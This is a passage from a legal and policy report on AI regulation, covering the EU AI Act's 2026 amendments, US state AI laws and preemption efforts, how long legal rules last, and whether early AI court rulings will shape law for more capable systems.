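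The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The Commission had proposed that the duties for the eight areas begin six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, recommend this kind of provision, which they call a sunrise clause. Parliament and the governments dropped the condition and made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date. A fixed date is easier for companies to plan around, but those that prepared early for August 2026 gained little, so others have reason to wait and see whether the December 2027 date moves too.

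The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model if at least one unit was lawfully on sale before that date. A company that first sells its recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Most software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason not to redesign old systems.

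The postponement did not change the review dates, so when the Commission reports in August 2028 on whether the eight areas are the right ones, it will have eight months of experience with the duties instead of two years. It will have no experience with the duties for AI in regulated products, which begin on the day the report is due.

Other changes reduced companies' duties. The Act had required them to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now requires them only to support staff training. The original duty had applied since February 2025, so it is an exception to the claim in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, that nothing already in force was rolled back. Most of the rules for AI in machinery moved to a separate law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendments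 as a general pause. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, and most transparency duties began in August 2026 as planned.

### A ban added in one negotiation

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. From 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission's November proposal did not include a ban. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Parliament and the governments then added the ban during the negotiations, which fits the pattern Schauer and Zeckhauser describe, in which a prominent case prompts regulation.

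The Commission found the same gap in its yearly review. It concluded that the existing bans on manipulative AI did not cover software that makes such images, because the software does not manipulate its victims into doing anything. But the Commission published this conclusion thirteen days after the deal, so the review cannot have persuaded the negotiators.

The drafters of the ban on "nudification" avoided writing a rule about one kind of app, like the 1988 law on video shops, by prohibiting two types of system. The first is any system intended to produce such material. The second is any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce it without much technical effort, if the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" steps to prevent this. The preamble measures those steps against the state of the art, so the duty will grow as safeguards improve. The duty will also be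 harder to enforce, since a regulator must show what a careful provider would have done.

The table shows how legislators can change the main parts of the Act, and what had happened to each by early December 2026.

| Part of the Act | Who can change it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start dates of the high-risk duties | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Postponed by 16 and 12 months |
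| Prohibited practices | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Two added |
| Uses listed within the eight high-risk areas | The Commission, by delegated act | Unchanged |
| The eight areas | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Unchanged |
| The 10^25 threshold | The Commission, by delegated act | Unchanged |

Every change came through full legislation, supposedly the slow route, and took about eight months from proposal to law. The quicker procedures have so far changed neither the threshold nor the list of uses. This may be because nobody has needed them yet, or because politicians notice a deadline with large costs attached but not a threshold that is slowly becoming outdated.

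### Colorado, California and New York

Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI in May 2024. Like the European proposal of 2021, it regulates systems according to their use, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It requires developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, they could not agree on a new text and postponed the date to 30 June 2026. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a court fight over the law as a test case for state regulation.

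California began with the most powerful models instead. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice and, a year after the veto, signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It took effect on schedule in January 2026.

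New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it in the new year to bring it close to SB 53. New York rewrote much of the law before its effective date of January 2027.

| Rule | Training operations | Additional condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
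| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can add or exempt models | In force |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost of more than $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Starts in January 2027 |

The American threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order the day he took office in January 2025, but California and New York adopted its threshold later that year.

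Dickinson and Frazier argue that many more models than intended have passed such thresholds or soon will, so that rules for exceptional cases end up covering normal ones. They add that computation may be a poor guide to harm. The revenue condition in SB 53 answers the first objection fairly well, because a university or start-up that can one day afford 10^26 operations will still be exempt from most duties. It does not address the second, because a small company with a dangerous model is also exempt from most duties. Newsom made the same complaint about SB 1047.

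SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Unlike the European Commission, the department cannot make the change itself. But California's legislature meets every year and can amend the law with only its own votes and the governor's signature, so a good recommendation could become law within months.

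### Attempts at a national rule

A federal statute can preempt, or displace, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Herbosch recounts in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

The ban covered "any law or regulation" of a state. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a case about a boat engine without a propeller guard, the Supreme Court read a similar phrase as covering statutes and regulations but not judge-made tort law. On that reading, the ban would have suspended laws like Colorado's for a decade while suits like Megan Garcia's went ahead. Congress would then have left most of the development of AI law to judges, perhaps without meaning to.

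In December 2025 President Trump instead signed an executive order creating an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025.

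The most detailed proposal in Congress has been a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reports a safety group's criticism that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft would displace state laws on AI development, probably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

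Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

A national rule could be better than any of the state laws. Regular audits would go well beyond SB 53, which relies mostly on what developers publish about themselves, and a single rule would save companies from following many different ones. But it would stop the states from learning from each other, as New York did when it amended the RAISE Act to resemble California's law. If Congress chose badly, no state would have an alternative law that showed the mistake. The EU has already accepted this drawback. Smuha notes that the AI Act prevents member states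 from adding their own restrictions on AI unless the Act allows it.

The June draft's three-year limit would make such a mistake easier to correct, since the states would get their powers back unless Congress acted. A similar deadline led to the ban on bulk collection of phone records. But the three years would cover the period when the first incident reports under SB 53 come in, and companies that had built their businesses without state rules would have a strong reason to ask for an extension.

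### Sticky statutes, or statutes that never start

Dickinson and Frazier argue that statutes are "sticky". A new law changes business models and creates groups that depend on it, so even a badly designed one stays in place. They add that a large market can export its rules, as when California's flammability standard for furniture spread flame retardants, some probably toxic, across the country. Events in 2025 and 2026 seem to be evidence against stickiness. Colorado, New York and the European Union all changed their AI laws before the main duties began, the European Union with less than a week to spare.

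Most of those changes were to dates, though. The EU kept its four levels of risk, its eight areas and its threshold. The main exception was the duty on staff training, which was softened, but that duty had been unusually vague. A legislature can easily postpone a starting date because few people have spent money on complying and the affected companies all want the delay. Once a duty is in force, companies that have paid to meet it may prefer that competitors have to pay too. The evidence fits a modest version of the claim that statutes are sticky, in which a statute is easy to postpone but its categories are hard to replace.

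These laws are also too recent to settle the matter. Congress's 180-day rule for stored email looked sensible for years, and the 10^25 threshold has been law for only a little over two years. Repeatedly delaying a statute also causes a different kind of harm, because the delayed statute protects nobody but lets a government say that it has already acted.

Herbosch rejects the choice between the AI Act and a moratorium. He argues that debates about AI law rest on two false divisions, between current and future AI and between safety and innovation. He compares the two approaches in liability and discrimination law and concludes that both fail by their own standards. He proposes instead to add a small number of procedural duties, such as documentation and clear responsibility for a system, to existing law. These duties depend less on what a system can do, so they should become outdated more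 slowly than a list of uses or a count of operations.

The early record gives this some support. SB 53, which mostly imposes duties of that kind, started on time, while the heavier European and Colorado duties did not. But the case for paperwork is weaker if nobody competent reads it. Dickinson and Frazier point to the environmental impact statements that American law has required for decades, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each although the government has little information about their benefits. A safety plan on a developer's website could likewise add expense without clear benefit unless California hires people who can tell whether the company is following it.

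## What made rules last and what got them changed

Laws written for AI are too recent to show how long they will last, so the table compares twelve older rules about cars, bank records and websites. It also includes one date from the AI Act, and the entries are in order of how long each rule stood before its first major revision.

| Rule | Source | Facts behind it | First major revision | Years between | Who made it |
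|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An online service that moderates posts is liable as a publisher (1995) | Common law | Accusations on Prodigy's financial board | Section 230 (1996) | Under 1 | Congress |
| Nobody can sue over the use of their portrait in advertising (1902) | Common law | A young woman's picture on flour posters | Statute allowing such claims (1903) | 1 | New York's legislature |
| Most duties on high-risk AI start in August 2026 (2024) | EU statute | Software with one intended use | Postponement (2026) | 2 | Parliament and the Council |
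| A driver unsure of a railway crossing must get out and look (1927) | Common law | A collision at a crossing | Return to reasonable care (1934) | 7 | US Supreme Court |
| The government may collect phone records in bulk (2006) | Court's reading of a statute | Secret requests, with no opposing lawyer | Ban (2015) | 9 | Congress |
| Disloyal use of a work computer can be unauthorized access (2006) | Court's reading of a statute | An employee who wiped his laptop | *Van Buren* (2021) | 15 | US Supreme Court |
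| Section 230 protects "traditional editorial functions" (1997) | Court's reading of a statute | Prank adverts on an AOL board | Exception for sex trafficking (2018) | 21 | Congress |
| Police need no warrant for email stored over 180 days (1986) | Statute | Expensive storage | *Warshak* (2010) | 24 | Sixth Circuit |
| Video providers need written consent to disclose what customers watch (1988) | Statute | Robert Bork's rental list | Lasting consent online (2013) | 25 | Congress |
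| European producers are strictly liable for defective goods (1985) | EU directive | Thalidomide | New directive covering software (2024) | 39 | Parliament and the Council |
| Records shared with a company lose constitutional protection (1976) | Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution | One suspect's bank records | *Carpenter* (2018) | 42 | US Supreme Court |
| No royalties on sales after a patent expires (1964) | Court's reading of a statute | A hop-picking machine | None | 62 so far | Nobody |
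| A manufacturer owes care only to its own buyer (1842) | Common law | A broken mail coach | *MacPherson* (1916) | 74 | New York's highest court |

The dates in the table are open to debate. If the poison case of 1852 counts as the first major revision of the mail coach rule, the rule lasted ten years instead of 74. The table also covers only famous rules. Few people write histories of bad rulings that other judges ignored within a year, so it cannot show how long rules normally last. It is more useful for asking why some rules gave way so much sooner than others.

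### Which rules lasted

Early judicial readings of statutes were not the most durable kind of rule in the table. The four listed stood for 9, 15, 21 and 62 years, and the mail coach rule, which judges made without any statute, lasted longer than all of them.

But the number of years a rule lasted doesn't show how much of it survived. Congress's 2018 exception to Section 230 concerns sex trafficking, and most courts still apply Judge Wilkinson's reading to other claims 29 years after he wrote it. *Brulotte*, the patent royalty rule, is fully intact. But exceptions had already removed much of the mail coach rule by 1916, and Cardozo removed most of what remained. So readings of statutes do seem unusually likely to survive intact. The two exceptions have fairly clear explanations. The law behind bulk phone collection had an expiry date, and the broad reading of the hacking statute divided the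 appeals courts, which led the Supreme Court to take the issue up.

Only the mail coach rule followed the textbook pattern for common law, in which exceptions accumulate until a judge finds the principle behind them. The Supreme Court limited its railway crossing rule in one decision, and legislatures reversed the other two common-law rules within about a year. The rule on shared records comes from the Constitution but has changed more like common law, since the justices have exempted phone location records from it but not bank records.

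Legislators rarely revised statutes, and their revisions were not always thorough. The European Union replaced its directive outright after 39 years. Congress took 25 years to amend the video act and then changed little except how customers consent. It has never changed the 180-day email rule.

Timing seems to explain whether a rule lasted better than who made it does. Three of the thirteen rules changed within two years, and seven stood for more than twenty. In 1903, 1996 and 2026, legislators acted before many people had come to rely on the rule. Cox and Wyden could also add their amendment to a bill that was going to pass anyway, because Congress was already rewriting telecommunications law.

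### What held the slow ones in place

Companies had come to rely on several of these rules. Web companies designed their sites on the assumption that Section 230 protected them, and the majority in *Kimble* gave weight to contracts that might depend on *Brulotte*. But reliance protects a rule better in a legislature than in court. Carmakers had organised their sales around the contract requirement and lost it anyway, because Donald MacPherson only had to persuade judges. Manufacturers did much better later, when they asked state legislatures for tort reform.

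*Brulotte* survived almost entirely because of statutory stare decisis, the extra weight that judges give to earlier readings of statutes. The Federalist Society's *Negative Legislation* quotes the Supreme Court's view that its readings "effectively become part of the statutory scheme" until Congress changes them, and says that in practice judges treat silence from Congress as agreement. A 2023 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, counted five justices who seemed committed to strong protection for such readings. *Loper Bright* a year later and *Callais* in April 2026 suggest that the commitment has limits.

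Agreement among appeals courts protects a rule because the Supreme Court chooses cases largely to settle conflicts between them. If every circuit adopts the same reading early, the justices have little reason to examine it. Even when circuits disagree, the Court resolves only about a third of the conflicts, according to research cited in *Resolving Circuit Splits* (Rinder, 2026). In a sample of petitions from 1986 to 1993, more than half alleged a conflict. The justices' law clerks thought only 14% of those conflicts were genuine, and the Court took about 16% of the genuine ones.

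Politicians, too, sometimes stick to past decisions they dislike. Tamir argues in *Political Stare Decisis* that this happens when an earlier event has come to serve as proof of a norm. Such norms can break easily. In 2016 Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, refused a hearing to President Obama's Supreme Court nominee, citing a supposed tradition against appointments in a president's final year. In 2020 he had the Senate confirm President Trump's nominee eight days before the presidential election.

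The threshold of 10^26 training operations may be a mild example of the same habit, since California and New York adopted it from an executive order that the president had already revoked. Tamir suggests that judicial stare decisis may be one kind of political stare decisis. If so, no one can force the Supreme Court to follow precedent, and it does so mainly because the justices expect it of one another.

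### How often Congress corrects the Court

In 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic defence of leaving wrong readings of statutes alone, writing that it is usually more important that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right", provided that legislation can correct the error. Scholars have counted how often Congress corrects such errors.

*Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) identifies 286 overrides, or statutes that change a court's reading, of 275 Supreme Court decisions. It counts any statute that rejected a decision's holding, would have changed its result, or would change the result of later cases. The rate of overrides rose sharply from 1975, peaked in the 1990s and collapsed after 1998.

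Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue*, had already reported a fall and dated it earlier. By his count, Congress overrode an average of 12 decisions in each two-year term from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 from 1991 to 2000 and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012. This drop of about three-quarters was much steeper than the decline in the number of statutory cases the Court decided.

The counts differ partly because of method. Hasen looked for overrides in committee reports, while Christiansen and Eskridge also searched a legal database for decisions that statutes had superseded. Buatti and Hasen (2015), in *Conscious Congressional Overriding of the Supreme Court*, accepted 25 of the additional overrides but argued that only deliberate ones show Congress responding to the Court. Even with those 25 added, the decline continued through 2014, where their count ends. Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo (2015), in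 *The Conscious Congress*, replied that an accidental override changes the law just as much, which is what matters for how long rules last.

The two camps also disagree about why overrides declined. Hasen blames polarization and, in SCOTUSblog's *End of the Supreme Court-Congress dialogue?*, the loss of moderates, especially Republican ones. Christiansen and colleagues answer that party conflict was already intense in the 1990s, when overrides peaked. They think Congress turned to subjects in which courts matter less, such as national security and benefit programmes.

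Polarization probably explains more of what has happened since 2010, as even they partly concede. Buatti and Hasen expected Congress to override rulings in bursts when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Republicans have held both in 2026, and divided government will not return until January 2027. But the law professor Aziz Huq said in July that the White House had done little to push for responses to the Supreme Court's rulings that term, according to Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026). Some of those rulings interpreted the Constitution, so Congress cannot override them with an ordinary statute.

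The overrides most needed for new technology have become rare. Christiansen and Eskridge found that most overrides updated old policy rather than rebuking the Court, often with support from both parties and inside large reform bills. The Copyright Act of 1976, which put fair use into statute, also overrode six Supreme Court decisions. These updating overrides fell most steeply after 1998. Congress left *Brulotte* in place even when overrides were common, perhaps because its rule was easy to avoid and few people had much reason to lobby against it.

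Christiansen and Eskridge reported in 2014 that federal agencies had taken part in about 70% of congressional overrides. They expected agencies to make up for the decline in overrides by adopting new readings of statutes themselves. The Supreme Court largely closed that route in 2024, when *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference.

Judges may also keep relying on a decision after Congress overrides it. *Communication Breakdown* (Widiss 2020) describes a study by Widiss and Brian Broughman that compared Supreme Court decisions the Court had overruled, decisions Congress had overridden, and similar decisions that neither had disturbed. Citations to the overruled decisions dropped quickly. Citations to the overridden ones declined about as slowly as citations to the undisturbed ones, and judges were still relying on most of the overridden decisions ten years later. This was partly because legal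 databases took more than four years on average to flag an overridden case.

The study counted citations without reading each one, and an overridden case may still be good law on another point. But Widiss also read decisions applying a 2008 disability statute that had explicitly rejected earlier Supreme Court rulings, and found courts still following those rulings.

### Sunset clauses

Dickinson and Frazier, who would rather leave most AI law to judges, want any AI statute to expire unless legislators renew it. They say a sunset clause "flips the burden of proof", because supporters have to show that the rule works. The US Congress has tested the idea repeatedly in surveillance law.

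The 2015 deadline worked roughly as intended. Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2016) records that the powers lapsed for one day before Congress renewed them until December 2019, with the new limits on bulk collection. Congress later extended them to March 15, 2020. EFF recounts that the House passed a bill that week to renew them for three more years with modest reforms, but the two chambers did not agree on a text and the powers expired. They included Section 215, which had let investigators demand "any tangible thing". Congress had still not renewed them a year later, when the Congressional Research Service published Liu (2021), *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*.

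Sunset clauses thus led to a negotiated reform in 2015 and to an expiry in 2020 that neither chamber had voted for. Investigators could still use the old powers in inquiries begun before the deadline, which reduced the pressure to renew them.

A larger programme reached its deadline in 2026. Section 702 of the surveillance statute lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and the government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on the results. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, reported on June 12 that Section 702 was about to expire for the first time. A temporary extension had failed with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). An expiry would not have stopped collection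 at once, because a court approves the programme each year and the law lets collection continue until the current approval runs out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

Sunset clauses work well for surveillance powers. The government wants to keep the powers, so its critics can demand concessions in exchange for their votes to renew them. In a statute that imposes safety duties on companies, a sunset clause would help the companies more than the people the statute protects, because the companies gain if the statute lapses and can simply wait.

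### Reviews and delegated updates

A scheduled review is gentler, because the rule stays in force while someone examines it. Reviews differ mainly in whether the reviewer can act on the result. In 1998 Congress banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and told the Librarian of Congress to consider exemptions every three years. The Librarian has granted dozens, and each lapses unless renewed. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew one that let people unlock newly bought phones to change carriers. More than 100,000 people signed a petition in protest, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014. The ban itself has not changed, since the Librarian has no power over it.

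The AI Act's first yearly check on its lists led to no changes, and California's first report on SB 53's definitions is not due until 2027. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a badly designed review can become "mere bureaucratic pageantry". They also doubt that Congress will write adaptive statutes, because voters reward visible action more than careful revision.

Legislators can also delegate updates to an agency. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts what websites collect from children under 13 and lets the Federal Trade Commission add to the kinds of identifier that count as personal information. The commission extended its rule in 2013 to photographs, location and the codes that advertisers use to follow a device, and in 2025 to biometric data such as fingerprints. This power should survive *Loper Bright* because Congress granted it expressly. The commission cannot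 change the age limit, which is set in the statute. The video act of 1988 gave no agency a similar power, and courts still disagree about how it applies to tracking pixels.

### Rulings meant to bind less

The simplest way for judges to keep a ruling from being applied beyond its facts is to say what it does not cover, as the justices did in *Knotts*, the radio beeper case. But such a reservation works only if later judges honour it. Judge Eagan approved the bulk collection of phone records without discussing the reservation in *Miller*.

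Federal appeals courts mark more than four-fifths of their opinions as non-precedential, so later panels do not have to follow them. In *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000), a dispute over a late claim for a tax refund, an Eighth Circuit panel held this practice unconstitutional. The government then paid the refund, and within four months the full court withdrew the ruling because nothing remained to decide. Lawyers may cite non-precedential opinions issued since 2007 in every federal appeals court, and judges can still find them persuasive. These opinions suit routine appeals. On a new question, they let a panel settle one dispute without binding the circuit, but they also let a later panel treat the next dispute differently without explaining why.

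Parties who settle sometimes ask a court to withdraw an unfavourable ruling as part of the deal. In *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a settlement does not normally justify withdrawing a ruling on appeal, partly because precedents are valuable to people outside the lawsuit. California's highest court had been more willing to let parties erase a judgment, but the legislature restricted the practice in 1999.

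Withdrawing opinions when cases settle would have easily removed some bad early rulings. But it favours the frequent litigants Galanter calls "repeat players", who can pay extra to remove the opinions that hurt them and keep the rest. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement left Judge Alsup's opinion in place, and the company had little reason to want it withdrawn because the part on training was in its favour.

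### What easy revision costs

All these devices make the law less predictable, and some give lobbyists a regular opportunity to influence it. The American tax credit for business research is the standard warning. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, sometimes after it had already expired, and made it permanent only in 2015. Until then, companies had to plan long research projects around a credit that might disappear, and lobby for each renewal. Few people doubted that Congress would renew it, so the deadlines did little to test whether it was worth keeping.

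Narrow rulings and postponed deadlines have a similar drawback. Police experienced it in the eight years after *Carpenter*, as did companies in 2026 that had prepared early for the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Permanent rules attract lobbying too, as the history of tort reform shows, but when a rule has an expiry date, the people who need it must act to keep it. An industry association can take part in every renewal, but families who campaigned for a law after one death may not be able to organise again five years later. Expiry dates also make rules less predictable, which matters more for some rules than for others. Companies can adjust to a new reporting duty within months, but a patent licence may run for twenty years, and the people who sign it need to know which rule will apply at the end.

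## Whether early AI rulings will govern more capable systems

The first rulings on AI systems rest on a narrow range of facts. Most involve a person who read what one chatbot had written, or a company that copied text to build one product. Nobody knows even roughly what AI systems will be like in twenty years, and the worry is that later judges will extend these rulings by analogy to systems that act without a person checking each step, run in very large numbers, or cause more harm than the defendant can pay for.

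Greater autonomy, interaction between agents and larger accidents each weaken a different part of the early reasoning. Warnings like those that helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's libel claim have no effect if no person reads the output. A judge can ask whether a company should have foreseen what one system did, but when hundreds of agents respond to one another, as in the attack on Hugging Face, the behaviour of any one of them may not explain the result. Damages also can't take more from a company than it is worth. A firm worth $2 billion loses the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a $200 billion one, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

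While a justice of California's highest court, Cuéllar (2019) sketched two futures in a lecture, *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In one, AI improves steadily and the world stays much the same. In the other, some people form deep emotional attachments to AI systems, and machines make many major decisions with almost no human involvement. He thought the outcome depended largely on whether computers learned to hold fairly complex conversations, which they did within a few years. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, goes further and expects AI agents to use contracts and courts themselves.

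### How an early ruling could spread

The most direct way for early AI rulings to govern more capable systems is through the appeals courts. Judge Smith's remark that Perplexity's shopping assistant is a tool and not a person is easy to quote without the limits he placed on it. A company whose unattended agents damaged a stranger's computers could cite it in its defence. Courts repeated Judge Wilkinson's phrase "traditional editorial functions" in much the same way.

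The American Law Institute could also spread an early approach, as it did when its second Restatement helped carry strict liability to most states within about a decade. Its council approved a project on AI in October 2024. The institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as finding principles "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines" to guide courts, regulators and technologists. Mark Geistfeld of New York University is the project's reporter, or lead drafter, according to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*. The project was still under way in summer 2026, with a meeting of its advisers scheduled for June 26.

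The institute calls this work Principles, a label it uses for subjects with little settled law, and judges will be free to ignore it. If they follow it, the first AI cases could also shape later law through the Principles, because the drafters are starting from existing doctrine. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* says the institute will consider later whether AI needs a more comprehensive approach. Drafters can test a rule against many imagined disputes before they publish it, which gives them an advantage over judges. Their influence also depends on their reputation, which another of the institute's projects has strained. In February 2026 two senators sent the institute 14 questions about mass resignations from its copyright Restatement, according to a news report quoted by Currier (2026).

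An early ruling can change what companies do even if no judge follows it. Solow-Niederman points out that companies may act on their own reading of a decision, whether or not it covers them. Suppose an insurer offers cheaper cover after *Walters* to businesses whose chatbots display a warning. Thousands add one, and standard contracts begin to require it. If someone later sues a company over an AI agent, the company can show that it followed normal industry practice, which counts as evidence of reasonable care. Contracts can also send disputes to private arbitrators, who create no precedent, so courts hear fewer of the cases in which they might correct the early ruling.

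Legislatures may also write an early approach into a statute. The AI LEAD Act is a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it borrows partly from a model product liability law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of state legislators and companies. If Congress passed the bill, statutory stare decisis would give the Supreme Court's first interpretation of its definitions extra protection from being overruled.

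In Britain, a taskforce of lawyers and judges has drafted a non-binding legal statement on liability for AI harms, including false statements by chatbots. It starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law. The consultation on the draft ran until February 13, 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. Even so, an English judge adopted the same taskforce's non-binding analysis of cryptoassets within weeks of its publication in 2019.

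### What could stop it

The four decisions most likely to travel all have weaknesses that a later judge could use.

| Decision | Idea that a later court could stretch | What limits it now |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Warnings can make a chatbot's false statement harmless in law | A trial ruling with two other independent grounds |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A claim about an app's design is a product claim | A trial ruling, followed by a settlement |
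| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | An agent is a tool, and its user is the one who acts | Smith's own reservations, and a preliminary record that Amazon now disputes |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Training a competing product on protected text is not fair use | Binding in three states, on facts about a search tool |

Judges sometimes reject the analogy. Cuéllar cites a 2003 case in which California's highest court declined to treat a former employee's mass emails to Intel's staff as a trespass to the company's computers. That outcome required an opponent willing to contest the claim. A judge who has heard only about chatbots also may not know which differences between them and more capable systems matter.

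Settlement stops a ruling from reaching an appeals court, which keeps a bad rule from becoming entrenched but also removes the case that might have produced a better one. A new statute is the surest remedy, but Congress has seldom passed one quickly. None of the four decisions seems likely to bind judges nationally within the next few years. Their categories seem more likely to last, because a judge who classifies an AI agent as a tool also decides several other questions.

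### Which disputes produce precedents

The disputes that reach a written opinion determine what later judges have to reason from. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched the US government's online collection of federal opinions and found 727 that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages, as of April 25, 2026. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central. GPT-5 sorted the remaining 559 into categories the team had developed by reading samples. Two people checked its labels on 50 opinions and found close agreement (0.86 for the type of dispute, on a scale where 1 is perfect).

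| Type of dispute | Opinions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in the lawsuit itself, such as a court filing written by a chatbot | 217 | 39% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% |
| Consumer protection, including misleading claims to investors | 86 | 15% |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 7% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 4% |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 | 3% |

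The number of opinions has more than doubled since 2023, but the largest group is mostly about how lawyers and litigants behave. Of the other 342, 136 don't specify what kind of AI was involved, and only 44 deal with generative AI, 25 of them from 2025. One of the 38 opinions on harmful conduct involves a claim that a railway relied on automated monitoring of its tracks instead of precautions such as fencing. That case is closer to the worry about unattended systems than any chatbot case, but there are very few others like it.

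Yu and Hutson compared these opinions with the March 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and misuse. About 26% of the incidents concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear equivalent among the court disputes. Discrimination and unequal performance accounted for 15% of incidents but 4% of opinions. Intellectual property barely appeared in the database. They conclude that federal outcomes depend less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. Plaintiffs may have to show a concrete injury or an intent to discriminate, and a near miss usually gives nobody grounds to sue.

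The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. If the opinions about AI in court filings are left out, discrimination rises to 6% of the total. Some safety failures are probably counted under "harmful conduct", because a person hurt by a faulty system would sue for negligence. A single researcher matched the two sets of categories. The search also missed opinions that say "algorithm" or "automated decision system" instead. Most importantly, it excluded state courts, where Walters lost his case and most negligence claims against AI companies are likely to be heard. The study is therefore good evidence about federal opinions but weaker evidence about American law as a whole.

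Even so, the first federal judge to hear a case about a serious injury caused by an unattended AI agent will find hundreds of opinions on AI but hardly any on that problem. Little precedent will guide or constrain her, and the most familiar analogies will come from copyright and advertising.

### General rules that predate AI

Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that the general rules of tort, contract and property adapt to new technology better than statutes written for it. Defamation liability, for example, depends on whether someone published a false statement and was at fault, and has never required a human to write the words. A chatbot's invention therefore raises the same legal question as a misprint, such as the one in a 1983 Georgia case he cites, where a phone book printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

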